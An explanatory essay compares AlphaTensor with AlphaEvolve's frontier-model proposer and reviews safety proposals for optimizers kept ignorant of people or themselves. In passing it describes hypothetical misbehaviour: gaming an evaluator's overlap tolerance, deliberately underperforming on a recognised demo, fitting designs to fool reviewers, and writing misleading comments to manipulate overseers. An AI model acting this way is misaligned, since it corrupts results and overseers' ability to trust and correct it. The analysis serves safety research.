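# Frontier models as code proposers and the ideal of optimizers without models of humans or themselves

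## What is the difference between an optimizer that knows only its problem and one that uses a frontier model?

An optimizer searches for candidates that score high on a stated objective, such as delivery routes that are short or code that runs fast. Most optimizers in everyday use contain information only about their problem. A route planner, for example, contains distances but nothing about what drivers think of the route. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, propose building very powerful optimizers that are deliberately kept ignorant of people, institutions and their own situation. They reason that a system that knows nothing about people would be unable to deceive or manipulate them.

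Some of the best-known recent work on automated discovery relies on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models of their day. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs by having a frontier model write them. Such a model gets its skill from a vast body of human text, much of it about people, institutions and AI systems. Google DeepMind had earlier built AlphaTensor, whose neural network was not trained on text. Both systems looked for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, so they are useful to compare.

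### AlphaTensor

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the method taught in school takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and the proportion of multiplications it saves grows with their size. Applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In general, a method that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications can multiply N × N matrices in roughly N^(log_n R) steps.

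*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for these algorithms as a single-player game. The state of the game is a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers. Its axes represent the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and their product. A cell holds 1 if the product of its two input entries is one of the terms added to get its output entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the block measures 4 × 4 × 4 and contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the standard method.

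A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w. The list u gives a mixture of entries from the first matrix, v gives a mixture from the second, and w gives the outputs that receive the product of the two mixtures. Each move therefore stands for one multiplication, and the game subtracts its contribution from the block:

S_t = S_{t−1} − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

where cell (i, j, k) of u ⊗ v ⊗ w is u_i · v_j · w_k. The player is done when every cell is zero. At that point the moves add up exactly to the original block, which guarantees that they form a correct multiplication method.

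The reward is −1 per move, so a player who reproduced Strassen's method would score −7, and one who followed the school method would score −8. The only other part of the score is a penalty for reaching the game's cap on moves, based on an upper bound on how many more moves the remaining block would need.

The game is hard because most interesting cases offer more than 10^12 possible moves at every step. AlphaTensor uses a neural network to propose promising moves and estimate the eventual score, and a tree search to explore sequences of those moves. The network's input is the current block, the last few moves (usually seven) and some numbers such as the count of moves so far.

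It trained on its own finished games and on 5 million synthetic examples. To make each example, the researchers drew random moves and added them up into a block, and the network learned to recover the moves from the block. Neither source contains human text. Google DeepMind (2022) describes the training as starting "without any knowledge about existing matrix multiplication algorithms", so the system had to rediscover even Strassen's method. It did, and it also reduced the 4 × 4 case to 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2.

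Human knowledge went into AlphaTensor's design. The researchers chose which whole numbers a move may contain and built the network around known symmetries of the problem. But these choices concern tensors. AlphaTensor is an example of a purpose-built optimizer, which its developers train from scratch for a single class of problems, with no general text in the training data.

An optimizer that is told only its problem can still learn to exploit facts about its surroundings through its reward. In a side experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added a second reward for how fast the finished method ran on a particular chip, but gave the network no description of the chip. The network found methods that use more additions than Strassen's and still run faster, because the compiler (the software that translates the method for the chip) could fuse those additions into efficient groups. If the reward had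 come from human ratings, the network could have picked up regularities about human raters in the same way. Keeping an optimizer ignorant therefore requires limiting the information in its objective as well as keeping text out of its training data.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve belongs to a family of systems that do program search. In these systems, a language model edits programs, code scores them, and the good ones go back to the model for further editing. Even when people want a multiplication method or a geometric arrangement, the candidates are programs meant to produce it.

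To start a run, the user writes a first version of the program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies the code that does the scoring. The user also describes the problem in ordinary language, which, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), helps the model understand what the user intends. After that, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, lay it out, the loop repeats the same steps up to thousands of times:

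1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent, which is the program to improve, and several others as inspiration. The sampling rule favours high scores but also keeps some variety in play, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.
2. A component called the prompt sampler assembles these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material from the user.
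3. The language model writes an edit. The edit usually takes the form of search-and-replace blocks, each with the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The controller applies the edit to the parent, and the scoring code runs the resulting child program. It can run cheap tests first and save the expensive ones for children that pass.
5. The database stores the child along with its scores, and the next round begins.

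The language model in step 3 is the proposer, and the code in step 4, which runs a candidate program and returns its score, is the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the proposer the generator and compares the evaluator to the fitness function of natural selection. The comparison is apt because, apart from the proposer, AlphaEvolve is a traditional evolutionary algorithm. Its database and evaluator handle programs and scores, and they contain no more information about people than AlphaTensor does.

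The evaluator scores programs using only fixed code, with one exception. Novikov and colleagues let users add grades from separate language-model calls for qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity. In runs with that option, a pretrained model helps decide which programs survive.

AlphaTensor learned by changing its network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does, after each batch of games. AlphaEvolve's loop has no step that changes the proposer's weights, so the knowledge in them dates from before the task began. What a run learns accumulates in the database instead.

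The language model is in the loop because of that prior knowledge. Earlier evolutionary systems needed people to write the allowed mutations by hand, and good ones are hard to design. Novikov and colleagues replace those rules with what they call the model's "world knowledge". For matrix multiplication, they started from a simple program that adjusts a candidate method in small steps to reduce its error. The proposer added random noise to help exploration, a penalty that pushes the method's numbers towards integers or half-integers, and several other common machine-learning techniques. The resulting program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications.

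Those devices have nothing to do with human psychology or AI companies. They come from the model's technical knowledge, which it learned in the same training run as everything else. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, worked with small models trained only on code, so technical knowledge can be at least partly separated from the rest.

The first AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to occasionally produce better ones. AlphaEvolve has since become a commercial product. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its release to all customers on July 9, 2026. In this version, Google runs the models,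 the program database and the prompt sampler, while customers write the evaluator and run it wherever they like (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*).

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists six Gemini models, of which a customer can choose at most two per experiment. The default was Gemini 2.5 Flash until the end of June, then 3.5 Flash, then 3.8 Flash, and has been Gemini 4 Argon since October 26, 2026. A customer who set up the same circuit-design problem in June and again in November, using the default each time, would thus have had edits proposed by models with quite different knowledge. Similarly, a safety finding about what one proposer does or does not bring to a task may not hold for the model that replaces it a few months later.

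Program search is also moving towards proposers that do more than edit code. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that Google researchers used teams of Gemini 4 agents to find quantum algorithms that need fewer resources, and that the agents wrote both the programs and the proofs that the programs work.

### Human models and self-models

A human model, as used here, is any learned representation that predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. Even a representation that only predicts which variable names a code reviewer will object to is a small human model. A self-model is a system's representation of what it is, who runs it, and whether its developers are training, testing or using it. A model with situational awareness has knowledge of its own circumstances and can also act on that knowledge.

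AlphaTensor has no human model. The closest it comes to a self-model is its network's prediction of the score it will end up with from the current position, which Fawzi and colleagues call the agent's "belief" about the tensor. But this prediction is only about how many moves the tensor, a block of numbers, will take. The network has no input from which it could learn who built the system, why, or whether the current game is part of training.

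Gemini has models of both humans and itself, at least in the sense that its weights can produce accurate text about what people want and what Gemini is. It is unclear what those representations do while Gemini is editing a program.

### Absent, stored and active knowledge

The task in Google Cloud's introductory tutorial for AlphaEvolve is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The crude starting program puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it, and the other seventeen with their centres 0.01 from an edge, where no radius can exceed 0.01. The evaluator adds up the radii. If circles overlap or stick out of the square, it returns a score of minus infinity and a short explanation, which goes into later prompts. The proposer cannot edit the evaluator, and the task does not mention people.

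Knowledge is absent when it is not in the weights in any form. Suppose someone applied AlphaTensor's training method to the circles. The state would be the circles placed so far, a move would add one more, and the reward would be its radius. After training only on its own games, the network would contain a good deal of geometry, but no search of its weights would find facts about programmers or Google, because nothing in training depended on such facts.

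Gemini's stored knowledge extends beyond its task. Stored knowledge is whatever someone could recover from a model's weights, whether or not a given task uses it. On the circle-packing task, according to the tutorial, Gemini typically discovers that circles near the corners and edges can grow larger, and it rearranges the others to fit. Given another prompt, the same model would write a competent paragraph about Google's business. If the knowledge behind that paragraph is inactive during the packing task, then the edit comes from geometry and Python alone, and one could in principle delete every fact about people from the model and get the same edit.

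Active knowledge is stored knowledge that the model's computation represents while it does the task. Suppose the overlap check allows a tiny overlap to account for rounding errors. A proposer that knows how programmers usually write such checks could guess the size of the allowance without seeing the code and make every circle slightly too big, which would raise the score but make the packing wrong. Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator to score high, instead of doing what its author intended, is called evaluator gaming or reward hacking. The proposer might also recognise the wording of a well-known tutorial, infer that this is a demonstration with nothing at stake, and put in less work. The first case would draw on a human model and the second on a self-model.

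Knowledge can also be active without affecting the output. A model might represent the fact that Google wrote the tutorial and still produce the same edit it would have produced without that knowledge. The cases that matter for the safety question are those where active knowledge changes the output, so detecting a representation inside a model does not show that it affected the program.

Under the safety ideal, an optimizer has no knowledge of humans or of itself. A frontier model used as a proposer cannot meet this ideal, because it acquired such knowledge in pretraining and no prompt can remove it from the weights. At most, the knowledge can stay inactive throughout the task, and whether that is enough is disputed. Some argue that it is, because if knowledge of people played no part in writing a program, an ignorant system could have written the same one, so the program is no more dangerous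 for its origin. The main difficulty is that inactivity would have to be established again for each run, including runs whose prompts contain the results of earlier ones, whereas showing once that the knowledge is absent from the weights would cover every task the model ever does.

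## Which designs promised an optimizer ignorant of people and of itself?

Between 2015 and 2020, AI safety researchers described several systems that would be extremely good at science and engineering while knowing little about people, or nothing about themselves. All of these designs exist only on paper, and they restrict this knowledge in different ways. The behaviorist genie design would keep the system from modeling minds in detail while it runs. The self-unaware oracle would learn about people from the whole internet and lack only a concept of itself. STEM AI would train only on technical problems, and its developers would also inspect its internal computation to check that it reasons only about technical subjects.

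### Blocking thoughts about minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user a genie. In *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a genie whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose school studied behaviour and avoided talk of inner mental life. The genie could still have a crude model of a person, for instance that an operator who presses the stop button wants the machine to stop. It would have no such limit on modelling material objects and technology, and Yudkowsky hoped that skill with these alone would be enough for some achievement that changes the world's situation.

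The restriction has five aims:

- The system should not simulate people in so much detail that the simulations could themselves suffer. The literature calls mistreatment of such a simulation mindcrime.
- It should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilizations. A system that predicted a hostile mind accurately enough might start acting on that mind's threats.
- It should not manipulate its programmers.
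- Its own internal processes should not amount to minds that could suffer.
- Self-improvement should be somewhat harder for it.

Arbital describes two ways to build such a system. One is a cleanly designed AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and uses the approved crude models for it. Suppose it were designing a hospital ventilator and needed to predict when nurses would silence an alarm. It would have to recognise this as a question about minds and answer it with something like a fixed table of response times, even if it could work out a much better answer.

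The other way relies on human supervision. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* covers AI that runs on algorithms its builders understand, perhaps on a very large computing cluster, and that does not rewrite itself. To make a behaviorist genie of this type, the builders would shape its abilities so that it never became good at modelling people. Human monitors could also have to approve each new subject before the system studied it, and they would never approve the manipulation of programmers. This takes a great deal of vigilance, because people would have to check every attempt even if the system tried to open a new area of human modelling once per second.

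Arbital also lists requirements that nobody knows how to meet. The first kind of genie needs a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the system might consider, resist loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the system to do its work. A similar test would have to cover every subprogram the system might run and every change it might make to itself.

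The designers would also need to reliably detect when the system starts to model a person, including when it models something that people partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the layout of a factory. An exception might let the system represent some of the programmers' intentions, though not well enough to manipulate them. Excluding aliens looks easier, because nobody has observed any and the rest of the system's world model would not depend on them. Finally, the restrictions would have to be reflectively stable, meaning the system would keep them when reasoning about or changing its own design.

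Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that the concept was so unlikely to become relevant that more urgent problems should come first. People would have to accept a massive loss of effectiveness for safety, which he thought would happen only if the world, or a group able to take it over, were very well coordinated and all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. A failure at that point would suggest to him a deep problem that would cause trouble in some other way.

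Yudkowsky thought a behaviorist genie would still need most of the theory required for any safe genie, but that the restriction could make the rest of the problem significantly easier. The two men differ over whether control can be nearly good enough. If it can, restricting what the system knows about people may reduce the damage its remaining flaws do, but if control either works or fails completely, the restriction adds little.

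### Excluding one subject from a system's knowledge

The genie is a special case of the idea in *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which considers an AI that does not model some particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it too crudely to be fully accurate. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this stably, and that the obvious problem was that most facts are linked to many others.

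One of his examples is an AI that predicts everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. If there is a boiler down there, the gas bill, the temperature of the kitchen floor and the plumber's visits all depend on it. An AI built to predict those things accurately would probably end up with something that worked as a model of the basement, even if it did not technically count as one. His other example is a mathematician who never finds out whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to nine, which shows that nine divides it, so the mathematician would have to avoid adding them up. It is also unclear what the mathematician should do when someone asks for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1).

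Yudkowsky thought practical cases might be easier. Partly excluding detailed models of people may be enough for the designer's purpose, and the AI could be allowed to predict the rest of the world a little less well. Even excluding distant superintelligences has drawn criticism. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* accepts that this is logically possible, but argues that it would be more practical to make the AI resistant to exploitation by such minds.

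Yudkowsky returned to these ideas in his fiction. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he wrote that he was drafting a list of principles for an AI that does one bounded job without destroying the world. A reader reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. (Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to accept correction, and dath ilan is the fictional world.) The principle of "behaviorism" is that the AI should not model other minds in accurate detail. Some other principles are included partly in case the attempt at behaviorism fails.

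Domaining, the principle most relevant to program search, means that the AI learns only what its task requires and, ideally, thinks about separate subjects separately. While working out how to build a molecular tool, for example, it should not reason about its operators. Domaining thus lets a system store a model of people, as long as that model stays inactive during engineering work.

### Knowing about people but not about itself

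In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed an oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. It would learn from a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, by predicting some parts from others. It would therefore know a great deal about people, but its model of the world would contain no concept of "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it was that project.

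A system that does not know it has inputs and outputs cannot take a question in the usual way. Byrnes suggested that simple interface code could query the world model for the least improbable scenario in which, for example, somebody finds a cure for cancer in the next ten years. The answer might describe a university scientist who combines two existing therapies, and people could then test the combination. Byrnes believed that a system that did not know it was a physical computation could not manipulate people or try to preserve itself.

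In a discussion with commenters, Byrnes explained how to enforce the limit. To plan its effects on the world, a system needs both a record of its own actions, such as having written a 0 into a register, and knowledge of their consequences, such as what the programmers do when they read that 0. Byrnes agreed that removing all trace of the consequences from the data would be very hard, so he proposed cutting off the record of actions. The software would keep information about the computation separate from the world model, possibly with a formal proof that the two never mix. He saw this as a security problem in hardware and software design.

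One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but saw no way to build it. The commenter argued that knowing you affect the world helps you predict it, so training for prediction could produce an unintended self-model. Byrnes conceded part of this. He had first argued that an ideal predictor, searching for the simplest program that accounts for the internet, would have no self-model. He then corrected himself, noting that the program it selects might have one even if the predictor does not. The same uncertainty applies to any large neural network, because its developers can understand the training procedure without understanding what the trained network contains.

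Another commenter argued that a system can do harm without self-knowledge. He imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. By luck it finds a flaw in the operating system, then learns that certain network requests return long strings of zeros, and floods other computers with traffic. Byrnes replied that repeating a lucky accident is much less dangerous than foreseeing an action's real-world results and choosing the action because of them. He thought a system without self-knowledge could only repeat lucky accidents.

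About two weeks later he replaced the proposal. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and suspected that it would make the system worse at modelling the world, since it is useful to know how you came to believe something. He now wanted to limit how people use the system:

- The system only answers questions.
- The questions are about what people might do in a world without advanced AI.
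- The developers fix the training data in advance and freeze the model after training.
- The answers come through the model's ordinary prediction interface, and it may not run simulations or ask for more data.

He also thought that a model's knowledge of people made it safer. A model that predicts how humans would cure Alzheimer's disease should suggest the sort of cure humans want, whereas a superintelligent biologist with alien motives might exploit a loophole in the definition of "cure". He later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction.

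### Leaving people out of the training data

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant thought that developers should decide early whether a system will model humans at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by software would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They acknowledged that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who designed it.

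Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, included a proposal of this type, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). STEM AI trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The developers also use transparency tools, methods for examining a network's internal computation, to ensure that the model is not thinking about anything outside this "sandbox". The narrow training gives the model little reason to learn about people, and the tools are meant to detect what it works out anyway.

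For each proposal, Hubinger asks whether we would want a model that perfectly pursued the training objective, and whether training would produce a model with that objective. STEM AI probably fails the first test, because the best possible solver of technical problems would probably have goals that set it against humans. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no one able to switch the model off. The proposal's safety therefore depends on keeping training from producing such a model. Hubinger thinks the absence of human models could make this significantly easier, partly because a model that represents agents such as humans is more likely to become agent-like itself.

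The same ignorance makes STEM AI useless for alignment research, which involves thinking about what humans want from AI. Hubinger notes that none of the other ten approaches has this limitation. STEM AI could therefore speed up the development of advanced AI without improving anyone's ability to align it. He suggests that developers might reduce the problem by using STEM AI on technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain. He is unsure whether that would work, and emulation would bring human minds back into the subject matter.

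### When a confined system builds an unconfined one

Hubinger argues that keeping a model's own thoughts inside the sandbox is not enough, because the model could still create another model that thinks about things outside the sandbox. For example, someone could ask a STEM AI for a better algorithm for predicting arbitrary sequences of symbols. This is a mathematical problem, and a transparency tool that examined the STEM AI while it worked would find only mathematics. But running the resulting algorithm on internet text would produce a system that knows about people.

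According to Hubinger, every proposal of this type has trouble extending its safety guarantees to models that the first model creates, and this is particularly hard for STEM AI. He thinks developers could either try to prevent the model from searching internally for good actions or plans at all, or allow only myopic search, which judges each output by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences. He is uncertain whether search can be prevented, since a model that can predict the best action for someone else in a given situation may have to search for it.

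Arbital raises a similar problem for an AI that cannot modify itself. Humans cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they invented calculators. An AI that cannot think in some useful way might likewise build a tool that can. Arbital therefore treats a ban on self-modification as insufficient without corrigibility or constant supervision.

How serious this is depends on what the system can output. AlphaTensor can output only lists of small whole numbers that describe a multiplication method, and no such list is a model of people. AlphaEvolve outputs programs, which can in principle train a new model on any data they can reach. On a task like circle packing, though, a proposer with a model of people writes a program without one, which is the reverse of what Hubinger feared. Knowledge of people could still have influenced how the proposer wrote the program.

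### What a frontier proposer keeps and drops

Program search with a frontier model and a fixed evaluator keeps the genie's bounded task, which the user sets. As in the supervised version, the proposer cannot change its own weights during a run, though a user could still give it the task of speeding up the training of its successor. Program search drops the approved class of mind models, so people approve the task but not each subject that the proposer's computation draws on. It also loses any mechanism for noticing when that computation involves modeling minds, since the evaluator receives only the finished program.

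Like Byrnes's oracle, the proposer learned about people from human text, and its weights stay frozen while it works. Unlike the oracle, it also has information about what it is. Program search also breaks Byrnes's later rules for use. He wanted a system that only gives answers, but AlphaEvolve runs each answer and puts the results into later prompts, so the proposer receives information about the consequences of its earlier outputs, although it may not recognise those outputs as its own.

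The standard loop keeps STEM AI's technical subject matter in tasks such as matrix multiplication and circle packing, but it drops the restriction on training data and includes no transparency tools. In exchange, a frontier proposer can work on alignment research problems for which someone can write an evaluator.

Domaining is the only limit on knowledge that a frontier proposer could still satisfy, because it lets the system have a model of humans as long as the engineering doesn't use it. No component of AlphaEvolve enforces this separation, so whether a particular run satisfies domaining depends on what the proposer's computation uses.

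## Why would ignorance of people make an optimizer safer?

An optimizer that knows about people could do several kinds of harm that an ignorant one could not, and preventing them takes different degrees of ignorance. For some harms, the knowledge would have to be absent from the system's weights. For others, it is enough that the knowledge stays inactive while the system works. Sometimes the knowledge may even be active, as long as it cannot lead to an effect that anyone would mind. For example, a proposer might use its knowledge of what people like to hear to add a flattering comment to a program, but nobody will see the comment if a script deletes all comments before a person reads the code.

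A frontier model already contains knowledge of people and of itself, so its users can only try to keep that knowledge inactive or block the ways it could affect the model's output. How much safety they should expect from this depends on which argument for ignorance they find convincing.

Most of the arguments appear in *Thoughts on Human Models*, where Kumar and Garrabrant discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. They did not intend the arguments to be decisive. Program search is a much narrower use of AI, so each argument needs some adapting before it applies to a proposer.

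### Reviewers who approve bad designs

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures for finding that out, such as asking them to approve a design. A system can learn the procedures very well, for instance by predicting which descriptions people will approve, and still produce outputs that aren't what people want.

Their example is an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its builders have tried to make it safe but are not sure they succeeded. They run it on data from a made-up city and then from some much stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Should the builders now run the system on the real city and build what it recommends?

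If the system models only transit, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. A system that also models the reviewers may produce a design that looks good because it was fitted to them, and a bad design that looks good can be easier to find than a good one. This error can only make a design look better than it is, because the builders rely on human judgement and have no separate measure of what they really want.

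An audit is independent when the system that produced the output could not have fitted itself to the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. When a system models people, its designs share more information with the reviewers' judgement. They compare this to a student preparing for an exam. The score is a fair measure of what the student knows if they study the material, but the more they practise on past papers, the more it measures how good they are at that exam.

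Suppose an optimizer produces 1,000 designs, of which 10 are good. Reviewers pass every good design and 1% of the bad ones. Then 10 good designs and about 10 bad ones pass, so about half of the designs that pass are good.

Now suppose the optimizer models the reviewers and adapts its designs to them, so that 10% of the bad designs pass even though the reviewers are as careful as before. The 10 good designs are then mixed with 99 bad ones, so only about 9% of the designs that pass are good.

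The general rule is:

odds of good after review = odds of good before review × (pass rate of good designs ÷ pass rate of bad designs)

Before review, the odds that a design is good are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Approval multiplies those odds by 100 if 1% of bad designs pass, but by only 10 if 10% pass. For approval to be as trustworthy at the 10% pass rate as at the 1% rate, the optimizer would have to start with odds of 10 to 99, or about 92 good designs in every 1,000.

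A better-informed proposer may well produce more good designs, since people use frontier models for their knowledge. Suppose it produces 50 per 1,000. If it also exploits what it knows about the reviewers, 95 bad designs pass, and about a third of the approved designs are good. The user has five times as many good designs as before, but each approval is less reliable. That may be fine when a bad design wastes a few seconds of computing time, but terrible when it wastes a city's transport budget. If the same proposer didn't use its knowledge of the reviewers, only about 10 bad designs would pass, and 84% of the approved designs would be good.

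Adding reviewers helps little unless they make different mistakes. In the example with 10 good designs and 99 bad ones, a second reviewer who independently passes 10% of the bad designs would bring the share of good designs back to about half. But if the proposer has learned to exploit a blind spot that most people share, the second reviewer might pass 90% of the bad designs that fooled the first, and the share of good designs would rise only from 9% to 10%.

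This argument therefore requires only that knowledge of what will get past the reviewers be inactive while the proposer works. The proposer can still think about Google's history. If the review is an exact check that no bad design can pass, even active knowledge of the reviewers can't help a bad design through.

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even a system ignorant of people would not make audits fully independent. When reviewers see a flawed design, they reject it and the developers debug the system. Over many versions, this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers fail to notice. They call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, in which the system itself fits its outputs to the reviewers, because outer-loop optimisation happens less often.

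In AlphaEvolve, people only need to look at the programs that survive the search, so human approval usually acts as an outer loop. But a language model can optionally grade programs during the search. It learned from people what counts as a simple program, so its grades put something close to human approval inside the loop.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that making audits less independent would increase the risk, all else being equal, but thought this effect was much smaller than that of getting the system's design right. He also argued that a system that passes an audit of whether it does what people want must already contain some information about what people want. This objection is fair for most of what people would ask of an AGI, but it applies less to circle packing or matrix multiplication, where the standard of success does not depend on anyone's preferences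 once someone has chosen the problem.

### Mistakes in the objective

Developers can have the right theory of how to build a safe system and still make mistakes in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such mistakes are more dangerous when the system has information about people. Suppose developers try to build a system that does one bounded task, but accidentally build one that pursues some objective without limit. The result could be a disaster even if the objective is about abstract puzzles, but if it is about human preferences and has the wrong sign, the system would work towards what people least want.

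OpenAI researchers made a small mistake of this kind in 2019, while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the model's text close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. Nobody noticed until training had finished. The model could find such undesirable output because the ratings contained information about what people object to.

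If the circle-packing task had the same bug, the reversed sign would give arrangements with overlapping circles a score of plus infinity instead of minus infinity, and the search would fill its database with them. They would be useless but harmless, and just as harmless if the proposer were an expert in psychology, because the score contains no information about people.

This argument requires only that knowledge of people cannot influence the objective. A fixed evaluator for a geometry problem meets that requirement, but one that includes human ratings does not. However, a frontier model has already been trained, and if its developers made a mistake in that training, the model would carry the consequences into every later task. The evaluator would catch only the consequences that lowered the score. To guard against such mistakes, a user would need the proposer's knowledge of people to stay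 inactive.

Shah did not find the original scenario convincing because it assumes that developers build a general-purpose optimizer and give it a mathematical goal they can never correct. He did not expect AI development to work that way. The mistake with GPT-2 was at least visible to anyone who read the model's output.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a system accurately represents what people value and works to protect it, someone else can gain by threatening it. For example, a blackmailer might threaten to harm a hospital's patients unless the AI that manages the hospital's money pays him. An AI that cared about the patients might pay, while one that only balanced the accounts would have no reason to.

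Shah replied that this is really an argument against alignment. Other people can threaten a system that shares your values, and immunity to threats does you little good in a system that doesn't. He would rather have the one that shares his values. Shah would also count it as a failure of alignment if a system shared people's values but handled blackmail badly, since people would want it to consult them before it gave up anything important.

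A frontier model can describe human values without caring about them, so this ability alone does not make it a target for blackmail. A blackmailer needs a system that cares about what he threatens and controls something he wants. A proposer that can only edit a packing program has nothing to give him, though it would if it also had access to a bank account.

### Harm inside the computation

Avoiding mindcrime, the mistreatment of simulated minds, was already one of Yudkowsky's reasons for the behaviorist genie. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models humans is more likely to commit mindcrime than one that doesn't. Humans matter morally, and a sufficiently detailed model of a human might share whatever property makes humans matter.

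Unlike in the other arguments, the harm here would occur in the computation itself. Checking the finished program perfectly or deleting it would not prevent the harm. Active knowledge would be a problem even if the proposer would have written the same code without it. On this argument, the knowledge must therefore be inactive in the strict sense, but only if it amounts to a very detailed model of a person. Predicting that a code reviewer will dislike a variable name presumably involves a model far too crude to suffer. Knowledge that is merely stored is also harmless in this respect.

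Shah thought mindcrime mattered mainly if alignment failed. If alignment succeeded, he expected people to end mindcrime fairly quickly, so that it would be a small part of the whole future. Someone who gives more weight to near-term harm could reasonably disagree.

Kumar and Garrabrant also mentioned that modelling humans could produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so predicting what a person will do can turn into a search for a reasoner that would do the same. That search might find a reasoner with goals of its own, which would then operate inside the larger system. They expected human modelling to make this only slightly more likely. Shah agreed that the likelihood was small and was not convinced that predicting human preferences would always increase it.

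A frontier model learns by predicting an enormous amount of text by people who were pursuing goals. If this produces a goal-directed part, it does so during training, so that part would already be in the weights when someone asked the model to pack circles. Showing that the model's knowledge of people was inactive during the packing task would not rule out such a part. Deleting that knowledge after training might not remove the goal-directed part either. By this argument, information about people would have to be absent from the training data.

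But in a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said that a system that cannot learn to reason from people has to discover reasoning for itself, through a large search that he compared to evolution. Such a search could also produce goal-directed parts, which might work in ways that people find very hard to understand. He was not sure which of the two risks was larger.

### Manipulation, and where overseers could draw a line

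A system might do things its overseers would want to stop, such as breaking into computers that people thought were secure, hiding its activities, or manipulating the overseers directly. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good model of human psychology makes all of this much easier, because the system can predict what mistakes people will make, what loopholes they will miss and how they will react. They describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space".

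It isn't obvious what "close" means here. One critic imagined a data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes the local police will solve, so that detectives can spend their time on those. This model and a system that plans the perfect crime both need information about what makes crimes hard to solve, but the model cannot plan anything. Closeness in subject matter seems to be a concern only if the system is also a capable planner.

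In program search, manipulation also requires a person who reads the code. A proposer could write a comment assuring the reader that a suspicious tolerance is standard practice, or arrange the code to draw attention away from it. AlphaTensor's lists of numbers could not have done this even if the system had understood people perfectly. The requirement here is that the proposer's knowledge of people has no way to affect them. For the circle-packing task, a user could run the programs on an isolated machine and let out only the position and radius of each circle, which is 78 numbers. When people do read and reuse the code, they have to rely on the proposer not using its knowledge of them, or on their own ability to spot manipulation.

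In 2021, Garrabrant explained what he had come to mean by closeness, which he now considered the strongest reason to avoid human models. He still thought a system that models people might drift into manipulating them, but he worried more about whether overseers looking inside the system could tell modeling from manipulation.

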